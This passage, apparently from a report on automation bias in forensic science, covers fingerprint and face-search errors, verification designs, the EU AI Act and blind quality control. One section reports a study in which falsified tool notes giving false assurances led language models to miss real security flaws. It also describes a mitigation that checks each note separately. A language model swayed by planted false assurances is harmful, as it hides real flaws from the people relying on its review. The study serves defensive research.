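The FBI's search system brought Mayfield to an examiner's attention. As designed, it compared the print with those of more than 47 million people and returned the closest ones. Detectives investigating the bombings would otherwise have had no reason to look at a lawyer in Oregon. Ken Smith, a member of the panel, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated errors by certified examiners. He recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one of which began with a computer search. His recollection can't establish the risk of error without knowing what share of all identifications began that way, but it fits the expectation that large databases produce very similar prints from different people.

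The system scored three other candidates higher than Mayfield. Green had already rejected every candidate from the other two databases, and had searched at least seven other prints from the case without identifying anyone. Some panel members blamed the error on the "power" of the computer match. The inspector general reasonably rejected this explanation, because an examiner who trusted the ranking would have started with the first candidate and probably stopped there.

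The software supplied a dangerous candidate, but Green convinced himself that it matched, and his colleagues trusted his judgment. An examiner who verifies an AFIS identification usually sees a colleague's conclusion rather than a machine's suggestion, and may give it more weight for that reason.

### When a lead becomes an answer

Police and laboratories often guard against such errors with a rule that a search result is only a lead. An investigator may use it to decide whom to look into, but needs other evidence before treating that person as the source. The rule works only if the other evidence does not depend on the search.

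Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit shows how a second check can repeat a tool's error. A shop's security camera had filmed a man stealing watches, and Michigan State Police searched a photo database for his face. The results included Williams's old driving licence picture. The state police sent Detroit a report labelled in capital letters as an investigative lead, not probable cause for arrest. Detroit police put Williams's picture in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. They arrested him in January 2020, and he spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he had nothing to do with.

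The line-up largely repeated the software's comparison, because the contractor had not been in the shop and knew the thief only from the same video. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man on camera, and the contractor then had to say which of six men resembled that man most. A line-up like this will tend to confirm any good look-alike, guilty or not. Evidence of where Williams was at the time would have been an independent test. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly followed one.

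A lead can also gain support more gradually, through the investigation that follows it. The FBI's fingerprint unit did not know Mayfield's religion when it identified him. Agents then put him under surveillance and learned that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. Fingerprint examiners had heard this by the time the Spanish police objected. Wieners conceded that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising, the laboratory might have re-examined the print more sceptically. Investigators who look hard at one person will often find something suspicious, so such discoveries add little support to an identification unless they would be surprising in an innocent person.

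Firearms laboratories have a formal version of the rule. The National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN) compares images of cartridge cases from different shootings and reports possible links. Each report says that a trained examiner must confirm the lead by comparing the items under a microscope. Scurich and Albright object that an examiner asked to "confirm" a lead is practically being told what to find. Their objection is reasonable, and "compare" would work just as well. Requiring the microscope is still much better than not requiring it, because it gives the examiner evidence that the database image may not contain.

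A high confirmation rate would not show whether examiners take the requirement seriously. Suppose 95 of every 100 leads are right. A perfect examiner would confirm 95, and one who always followed the database would confirm 100. A manager would see similar rates and would have to examine the five false leads to tell the two examiners apart.

Errors can also occur in microscopic comparison. Scurich and Albright report that in a 2024 case at Rhode Island's crime laboratory, three examiners matched items whose basic class features, such as those that distinguish one type of gun from another, ruled out a common source.

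### Software as the second reader

A laboratory short of staff could use software for one of the two checks. Software doesn't get tired or defer to a senior colleague, and it can examine every item instead of a sample. But it needs to make different mistakes from the first reader, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

In an invented example, two people at a DNA laboratory read each profile, a chart whose peaks represent genetic markers. The laboratory wants to replace one reader with software. On a test set, the remaining reader makes 10 errors. Program A makes 5 errors, 4 of which the reader also makes. Program B makes 20, but only 1 is an error the reader also makes.

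| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the program | 5 | 20 |
| Errors that both readers make, so nobody notices | 4 | 1 |
| Disagreements for someone to resolve | 7 | 28 |

Program B is a better second reader than program A, even though it is less accurate, provided that the laboratory has time to resolve four times as many disagreements. A hurried analyst might start accepting the program's readings without checking them, which would lose the benefit. A validation study that reports only how often software agrees with human readers would favour program A. To choose between the programs, the laboratory needs to test them on samples of known composition and count the errors that each shares with human readers.

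The same reasoning applies to running a second forensic program on a phone or computer. In the Casey Anthony case, a second program gave a different answer, which was a useful warning. In the Karen Read case, a second program agreed with the first, but this proved little. Two programs can repeat the same error if they share a decoding library or if their developers relied on the same published description of a file format, so their agreement adds little to the result from one program.

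A further problem with using a language model to check another tool's report is that the model's input includes the first answer. Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in software security in *Trusting the Tool*. They gave 11 model configurations from four vendors program code, some with a known security flaw and some with the flaw repaired, along with notes from an analysis program. They falsified some of the notes, reporting either a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

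False assurances reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models tended to respond to a false alarm by looking for the check in the code and finding it, but they more often accepted a false assurance, even though the code that disproved it was available to them.

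The study tested code rather than phone evidence, and the effect varied between models. If the effect carries over to forensic reports, a model reviewing one would be better at challenging "the suspect sent this message" than "the phone contains no messages to the victim". That would be unfortunate, because human examiners also find the second kind of statement harder to check.

Telling the models to treat the notes as unproven claims seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared on new code. The researchers got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed. When the notes gave false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs of functions. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

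### Rules that require a check

In digital forensics, the main guidance on checking is voluntary. The guide to error mitigation from ASTM, a standards body, recommends measures such as testing tools, confirming results by another method, and peer review. But "peer review" can mean anything from repeating an examination to proofreading a report. The FBI's report on Mayfield passed a peer review the day after Massey verified the match.

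Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and names automation bias as a danger those people should be aware of. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by searching for a face from security video, it forbids users to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for police where they consider it disproportionate. The article also doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer, so a police force could comply with the kind of verification that failed in the Mayfield case.

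The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

In August 2025, a committee of the US federal courts published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for comment. It would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert witness. A judge could admit that evidence only if it met the reliability standards that already apply to experts, including sufficient data and sound methods. The proposal would seldom affect forensic results, because most of them reach court through an examiner. For those results, the existing rule on experts would apply, and a judge would have to ask how the examiner knew that the tool was right.

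## Designs that make examiners look more closely

An examiner can answer that question better with a record of what they saw in the evidence before the tool gave its result. Keeping this record is one way to stop people accepting a first-pass output too readily. Other designs change what the screen shows, interrupt the work, or plant errors to see whether anyone notices. Researchers have tested most of these designs only on students or lay volunteers, or not at all. The Dutch police combine several in daily work but have published little about the results.

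### Recording an analysis first

*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes linear sequential unmasking, a formal procedure in which the examiner studies the trace alone and notes its distinctive features before looking at the reference material, such as a suspect's fingerprints. A fingerprint examiner using it marks the features of the latent print before seeing any candidate. The examiner can still revise the first analysis, but the procedure restricts the changes and requires a record of them.

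The linear approach mainly targets commission errors like the one in the Mayfield case, where Terry Green changed five of his seven original points after seeing Mayfield's print. If the file had shown the original seven points beside the later changes, a verifier would have had an obvious place to start. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory focused more on a linear approach partly in response to the inspector general's findings about circular reasoning in that case.

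An expanded version of the procedure covers all the information an examiner needs. Under the rule in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the examiner sees the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. The expert should never receive irrelevant information.

The procedure is harder to apply to a phone, because an examiner can't read the evidence until software has processed it. The nearest equivalent may be for the examiner to write down, before opening the tool's summary, which apps and dates matter and what traces an event should have left. In the Casey Anthony case, investigators knew that Anthony preferred Firefox. A list that began with "Firefox history, 16 June" would have made a spreadsheet of Internet Explorer entries look incomplete. Writing the list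 would take a few minutes, though nobody knows how many omissions it would prevent.

For fingerprints, the extra time an examiner needs depends on who encodes the print. An examiner who marks it by hand for an AFIS search has already done part of the analysis. If software encodes the print, the examiner has to find time for a full analysis that the search no longer requires.

Changing the order in which people see information may not be enough to prevent bias. Oberlader and Verschuere (2024), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 lay participants to apply a standard scale for the risk of reoffending to a written case. Irrelevant information biased their assessments, and presenting the case information in order of relevance did not prevent this.

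That result should discourage laboratories from relying on order alone, but it is weaker evidence about fingerprints because the participants had no physical trace to mark and still received the irrelevant information, which full sequential unmasking would have withheld. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, the same researchers' reply to critics, describes the study as an initial test of one core element and still calls the wider approach promising.

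### Advice before or after a judgement

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested more directly whether people should judge before seeing a machine's answer. They gave 150 lay volunteers from Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

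About half the volunteers saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The others gave their own judgement first. Everyone could answer high, medium or low. The table shows how many gave the right answer in the case where the AI was wrong.

| | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 37% | 66% |
| Answer when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34% | 43% |

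The large gap between 37% and 66% shows how much harm the AI's wrong rating did, because the people who judged first had not yet seen it. Testing whether an early judgement protects people against the rating requires comparing final answers, which were right for 43% of the people who judged first and 37% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the rating and only 32 afterwards.

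Only 10 of the people who judged first and 15 of the others adopted the wrong rating. Most of the remaining wrong answers were "medium", with 32 among those who judged first and 35 among the others. A fingerprint examiner's equivalent of "medium" is "inconclusive", so wrong automated results might replace more correct conclusions with inconclusive ones than with false ones.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking volunteers, nine cases and clearer witness statements, and the AI was wrong in three cases. Volunteers gave judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average judgement was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's rating and 28 among those who had. The advantage of judging first disappeared again once everyone had seen the rating. About 31% of those who judged first gave the right answer in all three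 cases, compared with 30% of the others.

Other experiments have been more favourable. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then made another. None of these participants were forensic examiners, who can draw on more skill to defend a first judgement and have more reason to stand by it.

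A recorded first judgement is useful even if it doesn't improve the final one, because it shows when someone changed their mind. In the first experiment, at least 17 people gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. A laboratory with such a record could send only the cases in which the examiner changed their mind to another examiner. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which the person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and someone else settles any disagreement.

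### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

An AFIS could show an examiner the same ten candidates in random order and without their scores. This might reduce both kinds of error, since the examiner would have no reason to look less carefully at the eighth candidate or to expect a match in the first. Dror and Wertheim say that randomising the order would be a very simple change to the software.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* proposes the same for face searches. Alternatively, the system could reveal the scores after the user has recorded a decision and document any later change to it. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest reminding users that the perpetrator may not be on the list and showing the candidates one at a time, both ideas from research on eyewitness line-ups. Their experiment did not test any of these remedies.

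The case against shuffling is that AFIS rankings are usually right and save time. Suppose each list has ten candidates, an examiner stops on finding a match, and the right person is on 22 of every 100 lists, about the hit rate in the American laboratory that Gardner and colleagues studied. If the right person is always first, the examiner makes 22 comparisons on those 22 lists and 780 on the other 78. If the lists are shuffled, the examiner reaches the right person after an average of 5.5 comparisons, so the total rises from 802 to 901, or by 12%.

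A laboratory might accept that drawback, but only if its examiners check every candidate, because shuffling would do real damage where they habitually stop early. If the right person is on the list, an examiner with time for just three candidates would see them nearly every time when the list is well ranked, but only 30% of the time when a list of ten is shuffled.

Dror and Wertheim's experiments do not show whether shuffling the list would help. In the third, changing the order had no significant effect on how often working examiners missed a true match. In the first, when examiners compared a true match quickly, they were more likely to miss it if it was lower on the list. But they had no reason to suspect the order, and may have neglected lower candidates because they expected little from them. Examiners who know the order is random might behave differently.

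Dror and Wertheim wrote that it would be "premature" to recommend best practices, including shuffling the candidates, from their study alone, because it had not measured whether the ranking helps examiners enough to outweigh any bias it introduces. The Dutch police have considered hiding scores and shuffling candidates, but Gibb and Riemen also want more research first. That caution seems right for shuffling, but delaying the score until the examiner has recorded a decision is less risky because it leaves the order intact. A high score beside a "no match" could also prompt a second look at a candidate the examiner had dismissed.

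### The Dutch police workflow

The Dutch national police divide a fingerprint search among several people. An examiner who knows the circumstances judges the print's quality and decides how much effort to put into it. The others see little more than a case number, an identifier for the print and the unit that entered it. They never work on cases from their own region.

| Stage | Examiner | Task |
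|---|---|---|
| Launch | First | Starts a search using the software's automatic encoding, without assessing the result |
| Review | Second | Compares the candidates; if none matches, re-encodes the print partly by hand and searches again |
| Repeat search | Third | Tries again if the second examiner found no match |
| Comparison | Fourth and fifth | Separately analyse the print, then compare it with the proposed match |
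| Disagreement | Sixth, seventh and eighth | Examine the print separately, then discuss it and settle on a conclusion |

The repeat searches are meant to catch omission errors. After one examiner gets a "no hit," another may encode the print differently and get a different list. The number of attempts, up to three, depends on the effort set at the start.

The comparison stage targets commission errors and uses a form of sequential unmasking. Each examiner marks features on the latent print in green, yellow or red to show how confident they are in each one. The reference print appears only after the examiner has completed and locked this analysis. The examiner marks any latent print features noticed after that in blue. If Green had used this system, a reviewer could have quickly seen from the blue marks which features he found in the latent print only after looking at Mayfield's print.

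The two examiners can't open each other's work. If they disagree, three more analyse the print by hand before meeting, with a temporary chair and no hierarchy. If the meeting doesn't produce agreement, the most cautious opinion prevails.

These precautions have gaps. The second examiner still sees scores beside the candidates. The fourth and fifth examiners don't know each other's conclusions, but they can tell from the queue a print arrives in that a colleague has already found a likely match. Adding some prints with false matches to that queue would make the comparison closer to a blind one.

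An identification takes at least four people instead of an examiner and a verifier, though the first of the four has little to do. Gibb and Riemen don't say how many extra hours this takes. They expect automatic encoding to save some of that time, since it often finds the match in a single search and lets trainees do useful work while skilled examiners take the difficult prints. A screenshot in their article shows 58 prints waiting for launch, 63 waiting for comparison and 12 in dispute. The disputes suggest that the examiners do disagree with one another, but one day's queue can't show how often, because disputed prints may wait longer than others.

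Riemen manages the system described here and so has a stake in it. The article's only evidence on outcomes is a remark that the police have seen error rates similar to those Ulery and colleagues found in 2011 among examiners working alone. If the Dutch rates are for finished cases, the extra people have achieved little. If they are for individual examiners before any check, they don't measure how well the whole workflow performs. The police could test the system by putting prints of known origin through both it and an ordinary one.

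### Pauses, forced decisions and explanations

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think. Medicine and aviation use checklists for this, and doctors may also take a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared explanations of an AI's recommendations with forcing functions, such as making people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations alone. People tended to prefer the designs that helped them less, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

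*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off in its review of earlier work. Asking users to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective interruptions frustrating. Too much disruption can also overload people and make their work worse.

A laboratory can limit the time that interruptions take by choosing where to put them. Suppose examiners run 1,000 searches with ten candidates each. A compulsory 30-second pause at every candidate would take about 83 hours in total, and would also teach examiners to simply wait it out. If the pause came only before an identification, and 220 searches led to one, the total would be less than two hours. It might be better to use that time to ask a question that examiners can't answer without looking at the prints, such as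 which feature would be hardest to explain if the prints came from different people.

However, a pause before an identification does not prevent omission errors. To reduce those, software could interrupt an examiner who is about to close a search after opening only three of ten candidates, or sign a phone report with several apps still unread. The software would need a log of what the examiner had opened, and it would not interrupt examiners who had already looked.

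Explanations seem to help when they make checking easy. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when verifying the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A phone summary that links each sentence to the messages it summarizes should meet that condition. An AFIS display that draws lines from 12 points on a smudged print to 12 on a clear one may not, because the examiner still has to decide whether each point is really in the smudge, and the lines suggest that it is.

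### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested simpler measures on 93 people, mostly psychology students. Participants acted as recruiters and picked five of ten job applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant. In each of two tasks, the researchers made the dashboard overrate two applicants and underrate one. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles.

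One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third group read that the law made them responsible for verifying the dashboard's assessment and that they would have to explain their choices.

The warning led to some extra checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 for the group given basic instructions. In the second task, the warned group spent longer on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. But only 4 of 18 measures of checking differed significantly between the groups, and the warned group did not choose better applicants. They still rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. A warning that raises people's confidence but not their accuracy could be a problem in court.

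The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices. This is a weak test for forensic work, where examiners may have to defend a conclusion under oath, but it suggests that a laboratory shouldn't expect much from a line on a form saying that the examiner is responsible.

The task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement, because every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Participants who opened more pages tended to choose better, but this may be because more conscientious people do both.

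The researchers also varied the display, showing some participants one overall percentage for each applicant and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single percentage spent less time on the first screen but checked the underlying profiles just as much and chose equally well. Kupfer and colleagues advise against highly condensed scores, but their results give little support for that advice.

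A warning about the evidence, unlike a warning about the tool, can bias a person further. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same student paper with a report from a fictitious AI detector that listed the AI-written share as either 7% or 87%. Half the teachers also saw four rather formulaic sentences in red, presented as passages to review. The table shows the average mark out of 100.

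| AI share in the report | No highlighting | Four sentences in red |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The higher percentage alone lowered the mark by almost 13 points. The highlighting made no significant difference when the percentage was low but lowered the mark by another nine points when it was high. Teachers who believed the report had some reason to give less credit for originality, but they also gave the paper's logical structure a lower score, from 4.5 out of 7 in the mildest condition to 2.9 in the harshest, although the argument was identical.

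The participants were professionals judging familiar material, which makes the result more useful than another test on students. But they judged only one paper, and nobody had independently rated its quality, so the study could measure a shift in judgement but not errors. Few real reports would be as extreme as 7% or 87%.

The highlighting was meant to mark passages for human review, but it seems to have given teachers evidence for what they already suspected. A phone forensics tool that labels a suspect "high risk" and colours certain messages red could have the same effect on an examiner. Du and colleagues recommend neutral report design and independent judgement by the teacher. A neutral phone report might show a flagged message in ordinary type, with the messages before and after it, and hide the label until the examiner had read them.

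### Planting items with known answers

A laboratory can find out whether examiners are still checking automated results by planting items whose answers it already knows. Managers can't learn this from any of these designs.

The Houston Forensic Science Center mixes whole test cases into its analysts' ordinary work. To make these cases look real, staff first studied each section's workflow and how evidence arrived, as *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes. The programme covers fingerprints, firearms, DNA and digital evidence, among other fields, and runs alongside the annual tests that accreditation requires. Analysts know they are being assessed in those annual tests, and CSAFE notes that they may behave differently than in routine casework.

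Blind cases can also show where an error began. Houston could trace most of its missed fingerprint matches to the search rather than the examiner only because it knew whose prints they were.

To test reliance on a tool, quality staff would need cases in which the tool is likely to fail. To test for commission errors, they could submit a print that AFIS matches closely to the wrong person because its source isn't in the database. To test for omission errors, they could prepare a phone with an important conversation in an app that the laboratory's software can't read, and pass examiners who notice the app.

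Laboratories could also plant individual candidates. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who cannot have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who were already dead. At present, if a user picks an innocent person from a list, nobody may ever find out. They quote a source that compares such a list to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". If the user picks a planted face, the laboratory can detect the error at once, before it harms anyone.

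Suppose a system adds two planted faces to ten real candidates, and all 12 look equally like the person on camera. If a user who makes a mistake is equally likely to pick any wrong face, about one mistake in six will land on a planted one, so each detected mistake suggests about five undetected ones. This estimate also depends on the planted faces resembling the person on camera as much as the real candidates do, because nobody will pick an obvious decoy. When the list contains no match, the planted faces require users to make 20% more comparisons.

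In digital forensics, a laboratory could plant false lines in a tool's report, such as a visit count that doesn't match the stored record. Kupfer and colleagues suggest programming deliberate errors into decision aids and pointing them out when users miss them. They cite process-control experiments in which people who experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. Planted errors might therefore encourage checking as well as measure it, though this has not been tested on forensic examiners. Software would have to remove every planted line before the report left the laboratory, because any left in would be fabricated evidence.

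For a busy laboratory, the main drawback of blind cases is that examiners spend as long on them as on real ones, which delays real casework. Quality staff also have to create them. Houston's fingerprint section received slightly more than one blind case a week. Rairden, Rearden and Stout (2021), who worked on the Houston programme, described its benefits and the challenges of maintaining it.

The hypothetical digital unit has five examiners and handles 60 cases a month, each taking ten hours. One blind case a month would take less than 2% of the unit's time but would produce only 12 results a year. If examiners passed 10 of the 12, the true pass rate could be from about 52% to 98%. At five minutes each, 100 planted lines would take a little over eight hours, less than a single blind case. If examiners caught 80 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%.

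The unit would still need blind cases alongside planted lines, because planted lines test only whether an examiner checks what the tool reports. An examiner could catch all 100 planted lines and still overlook an app that the tool never read. The unit could do both in the 180 hours a month that its faster software saved, unless managers had already filled those hours with new cases.
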